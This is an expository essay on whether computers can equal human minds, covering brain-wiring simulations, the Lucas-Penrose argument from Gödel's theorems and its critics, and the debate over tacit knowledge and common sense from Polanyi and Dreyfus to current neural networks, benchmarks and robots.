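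Work on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, and Philip Shiu and colleagues reported a computer model based on this wiring. The model's neurons are hardly more realistic than those of McCulloch and Pitts. Each adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model predicted which other neurons would respond and which would make a fly extend its feeding tube. Experiments on living flies confirmed most of these predictions. The model doesn't learn, and its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so it is far from a complete model of a fly. But it shows that a wiring diagram can be enough to predict some behaviour, even with very simple neurons.

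Mammals' brains are much larger. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare wiring with activity. A year earlier, teams at Harvard and Google had mapped a similar volume of human cortex and collected 1.4 petabytes of data. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at the same rate a map of all of it would take up about 1.7 million petabytes.

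Brain simulations have grown faster than brain maps. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions described a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Nobody has mapped an entire mouse cortex, so they filled in most of the connections from statistics. The simulation therefore represents a typical mouse cortex, without anything a particular mouse has learned.

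More generally, having as many neurons doesn't guarantee having the same abilities. A newborn baby has about as many neurons as an adult but can't speak or add. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, although nearly all of them are in its cerebellum. What a brain can do depends on how its neurons connect and on what it has learned, which a neuron count doesn't measure.

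For a computer, the program and its data supply this organisation. Turing wrote in 1950 that the problem was "mainly one of programming". For example, the circuits of the H100 chip have not changed since 2022, but a program trained today can do many things on it that no program could do when the chip first went on sale.

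## Whether Gödel's theorem sets minds above machines

The argument Turing called the mathematical objection says that logic prevents every program from matching a human mathematician, however much chips and programs improve. Its supporters start from theorems of the 1930s about what formal systems and digital computers can't do, and infer that a person can always see some truth that a given machine must miss. Hardly anyone disputes the theorems, but people disagree about whether they imply anything about minds.

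### What Gödel and Turing proved

A formal system consists of axioms, or starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are precise enough that a machine could check any proof. Peano arithmetic, for example, is a standard formal system for the whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. An inconsistent system is useless because a contradiction implies every statement.

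In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel gave a code number to every formula and proof in such a system, F. The claim that a given proof establishes a given formula then becomes a claim about two numbers, which F can express. Gödel used this to construct a sentence, G, that is true if and only if F has no proof of G.

An English phrase can refer to itself in a similar way. Take the words "has no proof in F when preceded by its own quotation" and put their quotation in front of them:

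"Has no proof in F when preceded by its own quotation" has no proof in F when preceded by its own quotation.

The sentence contains directions for building a sentence and states that the resulting sentence has no proof. Following the directions produces the original sentence, which therefore states that it has no proof itself. Gödel's sentence G does the same thing, using numbers to encode sentences.

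Suppose F is consistent but has a proof of G. That proof has a code number, and F can confirm by plain calculation that the number encodes a proof of G. So F also proves that G has a proof, which is the denial of G, and F is inconsistent after all. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G. Since this is what G states, G is true. This is the main part of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. (His proof that F can't disprove G either needs a slightly stronger assumption, called omega-consistency.)

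The reasoning in the last paragraph is simple enough to carry out inside F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that F is consistent, it could prove G, which is impossible if F is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

Turing's undecidability result of 1936 applies directly to machines. In 1950 he restated it using the imitation game, with an interrogator who describes a machine and asks whether it will ever answer "Yes" to any question. The interrogator could ask a machine M this about a machine N that, whatever it is asked, runs a copy of M on this same question and answers "Yes" only if the copy answers "No". If M answers "No", N will answer "Yes", and if M answers "Yes", N never will, so M is wrong either way. M can avoid an error only by never answering. The right answer is then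 "No", and a person who knows that M will never answer can give it.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

The American logician Emil Post drew a conclusion about minds as early as 1941. Cooper (2012), in *The Incomputable Alan Turing*, quotes his remark that "once the machine is made we could prove a theorem it does not prove". Twenty years later the Oxford philosopher John Lucas developed the idea into a full argument. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasoned as follows:

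1. A machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation, so we can write them down as the axioms and rules of a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, this system has a sentence G that it can't prove. The machine therefore can't produce G as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The machine is therefore not a complete model of that person's mind.

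An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine would have a new Gödel sentence of its own. The engineer could also program the machine to keep adding such sentences forever. Lucas answered that this program is another definite rule, so the machine still corresponds to a formal system with a sentence it can't prove. He compared the dispute to a game in which the believer in machines first produces a definite machine, and Lucas then finds something it can't do. He thought a random element wouldn't help the machine, because it could choose only among steps that keep the machine consistent, and a machine without that limit would not look intelligent.

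Lucas granted that machines might outdo people in nearly every way and that the question they fail on is trivial. He argued that minds and machines are different, and one guaranteed failure is enough to show this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if he is right, the computational theory of mind is false, and nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) admitted that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies more naturally to machines, but said that Gödel's gave him something more.

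The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He holds that minds depend on the same physical laws as everything else, so if mathematical understanding can't be computed, some process in the brain can't be computed either. Known physics doesn't seem to include such a process, so he proposed that an undiscovered theory joining quantum mechanics to gravity would. He suggested that the process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

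The evidence for this is weak. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the quantum states Penrose's theory requires would last less than a trillionth of a second in a warm brain, while neurons take thousandths of a second to act. Supporters of the theory dispute his figures. But even long-lasting quantum states would not be enough, because quantum computers can compute only what Turing machines can. Penrose therefore needs new physics. He says he has other reasons to expect it, but his main reason for thinking that the brain uses it is the argument from Gödel.

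### Machines that make mistakes

Turing had answered the objection before Lucas or Penrose raised it. In his 1947 lecture, which Cooper quotes, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that several theorems show almost exactly that. But the theorems don't limit how much intelligence a machine can show if it isn't expected to be infallible. In his 1948 report, he specified that a machine that judges mathematical statements must sometimes fail to answer if its users won't tolerate "an occasional wrong result".

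Mathematicians also make blunders when they try out new methods. Turing complained that we forgive a person's blunders and offer another chance, but would probably not do the same for a machine. He thought the objection therefore compared a machine that must never err with people who often do. If a machine's conclusions include some false ones, Gödel's theorem no longer guarantees that any particular truth is missing from them. Errors alone don't make a machine intelligent, since a machine that answered "Yes" to everything would affirm every truth and still be useless.

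In 1950 Turing added that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the limits Gödel's theorem places on machines. He agreed that we feel superior when a machine gives an answer we know must be wrong, but thought we shouldn't make much of it, because we have outdone only that machine and another may be able to answer the question.

Lucas replied that a person's mistakes are like the occasional malfunctions of a machine. People drop a contradiction when they notice it, while an inconsistent machine would assert anything at all. He argued that a machine that corrected its errors by definite rules would still correspond to a formal system and have a Gödel sentence. This is a fair reply if the corrections eventually end and leave a consistent set of conclusions. But no person ever finishes correcting their mistakes, so Lucas was comparing the machine with an idealised mathematician.

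*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) returns to Turing's point with mathematical definitions of accuracy and trust. It concludes that an AI system that never makes a false claim, and that people assume never does, must fail on some problems that people can solve. Unlike the arguments of Lucas and Penrose, this result is not meant to separate human reasoning from AI. People solve these problems by assuming that the system is accurate, much as Lucas relied on his machine's consistency.

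### Where the argument fails

Lucas's third step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional too. The person can therefore establish something F cannot prove only if she also knows that F is consistent.

| Statement | Can a consistent F prove it? | Can a person know it? |
|---|---|---|
| If F is consistent, then G | Yes | Yes |
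| F is consistent | No | For some systems |
| G | No | If she knows that F is consistent |

Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, the year before Lucas's article appeared in print. He thought it unlikely that anyone could prove the consistency of a very complicated machine. In 1967 the Princeton philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that the theorem still allows a person to be a machine. The person may be unable to find out which machine, or may know its program but be unable to establish that its conclusions are consistent.

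Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and in 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved it by a method that goes slightly beyond that system. But a machine whose axioms include Gentzen's method can prove this too, so the proof gives people no advantage over machines in general. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes the argument from Gödel as relying on people's ability to intuit the consistency of many formal systems. People do seem to have this ability, but Lucas's argument requires them to have it for a system as rich as their own minds.

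Logicians have failed to notice contradictions in their own, much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Alonzo Church and W. V. Quine later published systems that also turned out to be inconsistent. Each of these systems fits in a book, while a formal system equivalent to a human brain might have billions of rules.

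Lucas knew that his argument needed the machine to be consistent. He argued that anyone who offers the machine as a model of a mind must accept that it is consistent if the mind is, and that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency. He wrote that we must assume we are consistent if we are to think at all, and that we can resolve to remove any contradiction we find. But that resolution doesn't guarantee that no contradictions remain. His answer also establishes only "if I am this machine and I am consistent, then G", which the machine can prove too.

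People also can't consistently assert certain truths about themselves. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by saying so. Being unable to assert a truth about oneself is therefore no sign of lacking a mind, though the example doesn't show that Lucas was a machine.

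In his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, Turing explored how far one can get by repeatedly adding Gödel sentences to a formal system. After an infinite series of additions, one can treat the whole series as a new system and start again. Turing showed that this process can reach every true statement that some computation never stops. But someone has to choose the right way to describe the series, and no machine can reliably recognise the right descriptions. Turing assigned this choice to intuition, and Cooper takes this as a sign that he then thought intuition went beyond what a program could supply. However, the proof builds the truth of a statement into the description, so recognising a correct description can be as hard as seeing directly that the statement is true. Nobody has shown that people can reliably recognise correct descriptions either.

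Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, questions whether formal systems are unable to prove their own consistency. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, accepts Gödel's second theorem but argues that Gödel's formula for consistency is a stronger claim than the one the German mathematician David Hilbert wanted to prove. The formula is a single statement about all numbers. Artemov replaces it with an infinite series of statements, each saying that one particular number does not encode a proof of 0 = 1.

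His procedure takes any proof in Peano arithmetic and finds a limit on how complicated the proof's formulas are. It then defines truth for formulas up to that limit and shows, line by line, that every formula in the proof is true. Since 0 = 1 is false by the same definition, it can't be one of the lines. Peano arithmetic can prove that this procedure always works, but it can't combine the results into Gödel's single formula, because more complicated proofs require ever stronger axioms.

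Artemov thinks this undercuts Lucas and Penrose, but it does so only partly. Lucas needs a true sentence that the machine can't prove, and G is still one, however we define consistency. Artemov also describes a trivial procedure that Peano arithmetic can likewise prove to work. It checks whether a number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. If the number doesn't, the check is a proof that it doesn't. If it does, the system is inconsistent and can prove anything, including that the number doesn't. Artemov rules this procedure out because it contains no genuine argument for consistency, so his result depends on an informal judgement as well as a formal proof. Putnam's objection is simpler and doesn't depend on this dispute.

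### Penrose's second attempt

In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose tried to close the gap. He first argued that if F captured our reasoning, we could see that its axioms are true and its rules valid, because we would not rely on rules we found dubious. Chalmers replied in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that F might simulate a whole brain. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the brain, and we would have no way to see that they are valid. We also couldn't tell by introspection that we are F. We might learn it by studying brains, but we would then be using information that F doesn't contain.

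Penrose had another argument, which avoids this difficulty. In the version that Penrose (1996) gave in reply to his critics, a mathematician considers some system F and reasons:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F contains every method of mathematical proof open to me.
2. Then F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, because I trust my own methods of proof. F′, which is F together with the assumption "I am F", is then sound as well.
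3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ can't prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from the assumption that I am F, so F′ should be able to derive it too.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

In this argument, the mathematician never has to inspect F and find it consistent. Chalmers thought it avoided the obvious flaws in earlier arguments. He found the problem in the second step, where the mathematician is certain that her own reasoning is sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, he showed that such certainty leads to a contradiction even if the thinker is not a machine.

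Consider the sentence "I do not believe this sentence", where "believe" means to hold with complete certainty. If I believed it, I would also believe that I believe it, and my beliefs would contradict each other. So if my beliefs are consistent, I don't believe it, and it is true. But if I am certain that my beliefs are consistent, I can conclude that the sentence is true. I then believe it, which makes my beliefs inconsistent. This reasoning doesn't assume that I am a computer. Chalmers concluded that Penrose should give up the assumption that we know we are sound, not the assumption that our reasoning is computable. Perhaps we are sound but can't know it with certainty.

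Penrose replied that the contradiction arises only if beliefs can be about anything. He proposed restricting them to statements that some particular computation never stops. The sentence that causes the contradiction isn't such a statement, so a thinker can trust its own judgements about these computations without contradicting itself.

This answers Chalmers's paradox but creates a problem for Penrose's argument. Neither "I am F" nor "if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true" is a statement about whether a computation stops, yet the fourth step depends on F′ being able to reason with such statements. Shapiro reaches a similar conclusion in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*. Penrose seems to need unrestricted concepts of truth and knowability, and these make his premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions either invalidate his reasoning or require assumptions that his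 opponents need not accept. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz went further in 2025, arguing that our ordinary concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent. They cause no trouble in most contexts, but he thinks no serious philosophical argument can rest on them.

The Stanford logician Solomon Feferman checked the technical parts of the book in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* and found several errors, and Penrose accepted the corrections. The most important error concerned omega-consistency, which Penrose had wrongly taken to be equivalent to a statement that some computation never stops. In later printings he used the ordinary Gödel sentence instead. Feferman also pointed out that the book used "sound" in different senses, sometimes for statements about computations that never stop and sometimes for all of arithmetic. Penrose was right that neither correction refutes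 his main argument, but his reply to Chalmers depends on distinguishing these senses.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society. As the logician Roman Kossak summarises it, either no algorithm can capture the human mathematical mind, or there are "absolutely undecidable problems", meaning mathematical questions that no human could ever settle by any method of proof.

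If a formal system F captures everything people could ever prove, and everything F proves is true, then the Gödel sentence of F is a definite statement about whole numbers that nobody could ever prove or disprove. So either the mind is not equivalent to a machine of this kind, or some questions are forever beyond us. The theorem doesn't settle which is the case, and Lucas in effect asserted the first without ruling out the second.

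Kossak writes that Gödel believed both halves. But Hao Wang, a logician who recorded long conversations with him, reported that Gödel agreed with Hilbert that there are no unsolvable problems, which would leave only the first half. On either account, Gödel thought that minds surpass machines, but he didn't claim to have proved it. In a remark that Wang published in 1974, he allowed that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might discover it by experience. But they couldn't prove that it was equivalent or that all its theorems were correct. This is very close to Benacerraf's position.

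The history of the continuum hypothesis suggests that people don't automatically see the truth when their axioms can't settle a question. The hypothesis is that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can't disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't prove it either. Mathematicians have looked for new axioms to settle it ever since, and they still disagree. They may yet agree, so their disagreement doesn't prove that the question is absolutely undecidable.

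### The letter to von Neumann

In March 1956 Gödel wrote to von Neumann to ask what machines can do in practice. Turing had shown that no machine can decide for every formula whether it has a proof. But a machine can always decide, by trying every possibility, whether a formula has a proof of at most *n* symbols. Gödel wanted to know how many steps this must take and whether a machine could avoid an exhaustive search (Meyer 2016, *Philosophical Solution to P=?NP*).

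With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>1,699</sup>, strings of 1,000 symbols, and no machine could ever check them all. Gödel considered the possibility that, for a proof of *n* symbols, the best method needs only about *n* or *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, multiplied by some constant. If *n* is 1,000, *n*<sup>2</sup> is a million, and if the constant were small, a present-day computer would finish in a fraction of a second.

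Gödel told von Neumann that a machine that could quickly determine whether a statement has a proof of length *n* would have consequences of the greatest importance. The machine would search for a proof of the statement and then for a proof of its denial. A mathematician could choose *n* so large that if neither proof existed at that length, there would be no point in thinking more about the problem. Gödel concluded that such a machine could completely replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Mathematicians would still have to decide which questions to ask, and they might want to understand the proofs.

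Gödel believed that minds surpass machines in principle, but he also saw that machines might take over most of a mathematician's work. This would not contradict the incompleteness theorems. The machine still couldn't prove the Gödel sentence of the system it was using, but few of the questions mathematicians ask are of that kind.

No reply from von Neumann to Gödel's letter is known. Meyer argues that von Neumann would have ignored it because he had moved on from logical models of computing. But in 1948 von Neumann had called for a theory that counts the steps a machine needs, and Gödel was asking for such a count. In the 1970s computer scientists independently arrived at essentially the same problem, now called P versus NP. The problem is whether a computer can quickly find a solution whenever it can quickly check one.

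The negative answer that most computer scientists expect wouldn't put people above machines, since people also have to search for proofs and have no known method that always succeeds quickly. Machines could still find many proofs, because a negative answer would rule out only a fast method that works in every case. Programs have recently proved difficult theorems without such a method.

### What would reopen the argument

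The argument from Gödel would become serious again if someone showed that people can recognise the consistency of any consistent system, including one as complex as their own minds. The evidence would have to show how people do this and why no program could use the same method. A record of correct answers, however long, would not be enough, because a machine could give the same answers from a stored table.

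If experimenters found a physical process in neurons that no Turing machine can imitate, and showed that mathematical reasoning depends on it, Penrose's conclusion would have support even if his argument from Gödel is wrong. The discovery would be evidence of a limit on digital computers but not necessarily on all machines, since engineers might learn to build the same process into a device.

Logicians could also rescue Penrose's second argument by finding a consistent theory of truth and knowledge in which every step of the argument is valid. The theory would have to avoid any assumption about human knowledge that a believer in thinking machines could reasonably deny.

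## Whether know-how and common sense can be given to a machine

Other critics base their case for the limits of machines on everyday skills rather than on Gödel's work in logic. People take hints, cross busy roads and ride bicycles without being able to say how they do it. These critics argue that a programmer can give a machine only what someone can state, and that most human skill can't be stated. Turing heard an early version of this argument at Manchester in 1949 and answered another in print the following year. Engineers have since answered it differently, by building machines that learn skills nobody has put into words.

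### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing accepted the premise of the objection from informality, that nobody can write rules telling a person what to do in every circumstance. A driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one. If a fault lights both at once, it may be safest to stop, but stopping may cause a further difficulty that needs another rule. Turing thought that no list of rules would ever be complete, even for traffic lights.

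He reconstructed the rest of the argument as follows:

1. If each person had a definite set of rules of conduct, people would be no better than machines.
2. There are no such rules.
3. So people are not machines.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Rain makes the street wet, but a dry sky doesn't prove that the street is dry, because someone may have washed it. Similarly, people might be machines without having rules of conduct.

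Turing suspected that the argument seemed convincing because people confused two kinds of rule. A rule of conduct is an instruction that a person can be aware of and act on, such as "stop at red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The argument becomes valid if it refers to laws of behaviour, because anything not governed by such laws can't be a machine. But its second premise is then that no complete set of laws governs what people do, and nobody has evidence for that. We can look for such laws only by scientific observation, and we could never say we had searched enough to rule them out.

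Turing supported this with a small program on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage, and when someone typed in a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict the answer for a number they had not tried. There are about 10<sup>16</sup> such numbers, so in a thousand years, which Turing considered a reasonable time to search, an observer trying one every two seconds would get through fewer than two in every million. The program followed exact laws that an observer would probably never discover, so our failure to find the laws of human behaviour is no evidence that there aren't any.

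This refutes the argument that people can't be machines, but it makes the practical problem look harder. If people can't work out a short program from its replies, they are unlikely to work out a person's program by watching that person. Turing hoped to avoid this difficulty with his child machine, which would learn its own rules.

### Polanyi and what people can't tell

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who had moved to social studies at Manchester, thought that more rules alone would not solve the problem. On 27 October 1949 he, Turing, Newman, Jefferson and others met in the university's philosophy seminar. According to the minutes, published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Polanyi said that a mind, unlike a machine, cannot be fully specified. Turing answered that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet.

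Turing also gave the example of doing a sum on a blackboard. The person consciously follows a method of addition, while a neural mechanism works unconsciously the whole time. He said that people should keep the two separate, which anticipates his later distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour.

Polanyi was not persuaded. He argued that any description of the mind relies on something it leaves unspecified, and he developed the point in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). *Michael Polanyi* (Blum, 2010) quotes a passage in which Polanyi says that a system of symbols and rules works as logic only for a person who can identify the symbols, knows what they mean and accepts that a proof proves something. These acts are not steps in the system. Polanyi accepted that people could keep reducing the informal part, but he thought it nonsensical to try to eliminate it. This is a good account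 of what a person does with a formal system, but it bears less on what a machine can do, because a computer can carry out rules without accepting them.

Polanyi's bicycle is a better example for the critics. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side turns the handlebars towards that side, and the resulting curve brings the bicycle upright again. For a bicycle leaning at an angle θ and moving at speed *v*, the radius *r* of the curve that balances it is given by

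*r* = *v*<sup>2</sup>/(*g* tan θ),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A cyclist leaning 5 degrees at 5 metres a second needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed the radius is only about 7 metres. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off. Polanyi summed up such cases in 1966 by saying that "we can know more than we can tell".

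He was right about cyclists, but his example counts against machines only if they have to be told how to perform a skill. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen wrote a program that learned to balance and steer a simulated bicycle by trial and error. They penalised it for falling but gave it no rule for staying upright.

### Dreyfus against programmed intelligence

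The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned these ideas into predictions about computers. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) argued that people process information in three ways that no digital computer can. They keep many facts at the edge of their awareness without examining each one. They distinguish what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. They also tolerate ambiguity, making a meaning only as exact as the situation requires.

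A programmer who tries to do without these abilities, he argued, runs into one of three difficulties. The first is that too many facts might matter. Someone betting on a horse can usually consider its age, its jockey and its past races, but now and then the deciding fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that checks every possibility never finishes, and one that ignores the unusual ones will sometimes do worse than a sensible person. The second difficulty is that a program needs a plan to pick out the relevant facts. If another program has to make that plan, it needs a plan too, and so on without end. People stop the regress because their needs, often vague, make some things matter to them.

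The third difficulty is that the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, whose meanings depend on it in turn. If a computer has to settle each meaning exactly before it can settle the next, it cannot settle any of them.

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activity into four areas.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
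| Informal activity | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | Not programmable |
| Simple formal systems | Nim, checkers, reading a typed page | Programmable |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, difficult proofs | Programmable only to a small extent |

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus emphasized the body more. He argued that people know their surroundings by moving about in them and using things for human purposes. A chair, for example, is something to sit on for creatures whose knees bend as ours do and who live among tables and desks. On this view, a list of facts about chairs can't replace having such a body and growing up with other people who sit. Dreyfus did not rule out every form of artificial intelligence. According to a summary of *Mind Over Machine* (1986), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, he thought a device with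 human-like intelligence would need a body and a society more or less like ours.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a scathing critique, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that Dreyfus would consider the most obvious method for a task, see that it failed, and conclude that no method could succeed. Dreyfus worried about how long a computer would take to find an item in a long list, as if it had to read every entry. A program that starts in the middle of an alphabetical list and keeps halving it needs at most 20 comparisons to find one name in a million. Papert also objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s, and he reported with some pleasure that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus.

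Papert was right about the logic. The horse-racing argument shows that a machine can't examine every fact one by one, but people don't do that either. But he had no method for judging relevance, and for decades nobody else had a good one. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a 2021 review in The New Atlantis, showed why the problem is so hard. The reviewer knows endless facts about his coffee mug, including that it will hold a handful of batteries and played no part in the French Revolution. When a draught blows through the window, the only fact that matters is that the mug can serve as a paperweight.

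### Denning's restatement

Peter Denning, an American computer scientist known for his work on computer memory, revived the argument in July 2026. In *Turing's Mistake*, Denning (2026) attributes to Turing the assumptions that intelligence is disembodied and that the Turing test can determine whether it is present. He thinks these assumptions led researchers to overlook tacit knowledge, which he considers essential to human intelligence and impossible for machines ever to acquire. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five kinds of tacit knowledge: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture.

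Turing didn't fully share the first assumption. He preferred to start with a machine that had little or no body because he expected faster progress that way. But he ended his 1950 paper by saying that people might also give a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teach it English as one teaches a child. He didn't know which approach was right and wanted people to try both. He also didn't treat failure in the imitation game as proof that a machine couldn't think.

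Denning's main argument, which doesn't depend on Turing, is that a computer can work only on what someone or something has encoded in a physical form. A virtuoso violinist can't describe how to play beautifully, so Denning concludes that nobody can encode the skill. His best evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as separate statements. After 40 years Cyc had about 25 million entries, but Denning says they still didn't provide enough common sense to make computer programs experts.

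Cyc is strong evidence that people can't supply common sense by writing it down, but a machine might still be able to encode it itself. Denning comes close to admitting this when he says that neural networks will develop tacit knowledge of their own that people can't read. He thinks it will be alien to ours. He may be right, but a machine with alien know-how could still be as good at a task as a person.

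### Learning what nobody can state

A small example shows how a machine can acquire know-how that nobody has written down. Suppose a unit in a neural network receives the brightness of two neighbouring points (1 for bright, 0 for dark), multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. It should output 1 when only the left point is bright and 0 when both are. Its weights start at 0.1 and 0.2. After each example, a program subtracts the actual output from the wanted one to get the error, then adds to each weight half the error times that weight's input.

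| Points shown | Wanted output | Actual output | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| bright, dark | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 and 0.20 |
| bright, bright | 0 | 0.75 | 0.18 and −0.18 |
| bright, dark | 1 | 0.18 | 0.59 and −0.18 |
| bright, bright | 0 | 0.41 | 0.38 and −0.38 |

If the examples keep alternating, the weights approach 1 and −1. The unit has then learned, without being programmed to, to subtract the right brightness from the left, so it detects an edge where a bright area meets a dark one.

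The Toronto network that won the ImageNet photograph competition in 2012 learned in a similar way, but it had eight layers of units. Each layer worked on the output of the one before, and the training program traced the final error back through all eight to find how to change every weight. Many units in the first layer learned to detect edges and patches of colour. Later layers combined these into textures, parts of objects and finally categories such as breeds of dog. The people who labelled the photographs had only to recognise a dog, not explain how they did it. The network acquired their tacit knowledge from examples, much as an apprentice learns by watching, and did not need von Neumann's endless catalogue of visual likenesses.

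A network that learns from examples may pick up something accidental, a weakness Dreyfus would have recognised. In 2018 Sara Beery and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology pointed out that a classifier could recognise cows in a meadow but miss them on a beach, apparently because most cows in its training photographs stood on grass. Dreyfus and his brother had already discussed learning networks in a 1988 essay that contrasted researchers who programmed symbols with those who tried to imitate neurons. The brothers were more sympathetic to the second group but thought that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and had a human-like body.

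Language models removed the need for labels, because the text itself supplies the answers. Engineers train a model by hiding the next word of a text and adjusting the weights to make the right word more probable. To predict how the sentence "The wind was getting up, so she put her mug on the..." continues, it helps to know that wind blows papers away and that a mug can hold them down. One model trained on enough text can translate, answer riddles and explain jokes, although nobody wrote a separate program for each task.

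These models also avoid the circle that Dreyfus described. A model starts with a rough list of numbers for every word and revises all the lists together, layer after layer, using the surrounding words, so it never has to fully settle one word's meaning before it starts on the next. Current language models easily handle an example that the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, on whom Dreyfus relied, gave in 1960. Bar-Hillel said that no program anyone could imagine would let a computer work out that the pen in "The box was in the pen", a sentence about a child's toy box, is an enclosure rather than a writing tool.

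### Tests of common sense

Researchers have tried to measure common sense with questions that people find easy. In 2012, Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed asking what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. A larger set called WinoGrande has about 44,000 questions of this type. People get 94 per cent right, and OpenAI reported 87.5 per cent for GPT-4 in 2023.

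Global PIQA, which 335 researchers from 65 countries wrote in 2025, is a harder test of Denning's claim about culture. Each question offers two ways to do or complete something, only one of which makes physical sense, and more than half the questions refer to local foods, customs or traditions. In November 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.4 per cent correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers found that the models they tested did worse in languages with little written material, by as much as 37 percentage points. This suggests that how much a model can learn about a culture depends on how much its people have written down.

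In all these tests, the question writer has already decided what is relevant. SimpleBench, which the YouTube channel AI Explained released in 2024, adds distracting details to correct for this. One question describes someone putting ice cubes into a hot frying pan, gives enough numbers for an arithmetic problem, and asks how many whole cubes remain. The arithmetic doesn't matter because the ice melts. Nine people averaged 83.7 per cent on the test. The best model scored 41.7 per cent at its release, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4 per cent a little over a year later. Models were still more easily distracted than people, but the gap had shrunk quickly.

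Models have had more difficulty with video. In June 2025 Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta released IntPhys 2, which shows simulated scenes that are either possible or impossible. In an impossible scene, for example, an object may vanish behind a screen or pass through something solid. People identified the impossible scenes almost perfectly, while most models performed at about chance level. Infants notice some such violations within their first year. The result supports the view that text is a poor substitute for watching and handling things, although it applies only to the models of mid-2025.

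### Robots

According to Papert, Dreyfus argued in a philosophy journal in September 1967 that a computer-controlled arm would probably be too slow for ping-pong. *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot* (2026), by Peter Dürr and colleagues at Sony AI, describes Ace, a robot that plays the game well. Ace's arm has eight joints. According to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026), Dürr considers this the smallest number that allows competitive shots: three joints position the racket, two set its angle, and three control the speed and strength of the shot. Nine cameras locate the ball, and three other systems measure its spin. Ace learned to control its arm by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, according to Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players*.

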